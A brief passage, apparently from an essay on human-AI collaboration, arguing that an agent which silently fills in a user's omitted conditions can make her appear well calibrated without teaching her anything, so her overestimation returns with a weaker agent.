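A tool can also close the overestimation gap without teaching the user anything. If a better agent filled in what Maria left out without telling her, its results might match her predictions, and she would look well calibrated. But if her company switched to a weaker agent, she would overestimate again, because she would not have learned which conditions she leaves out.
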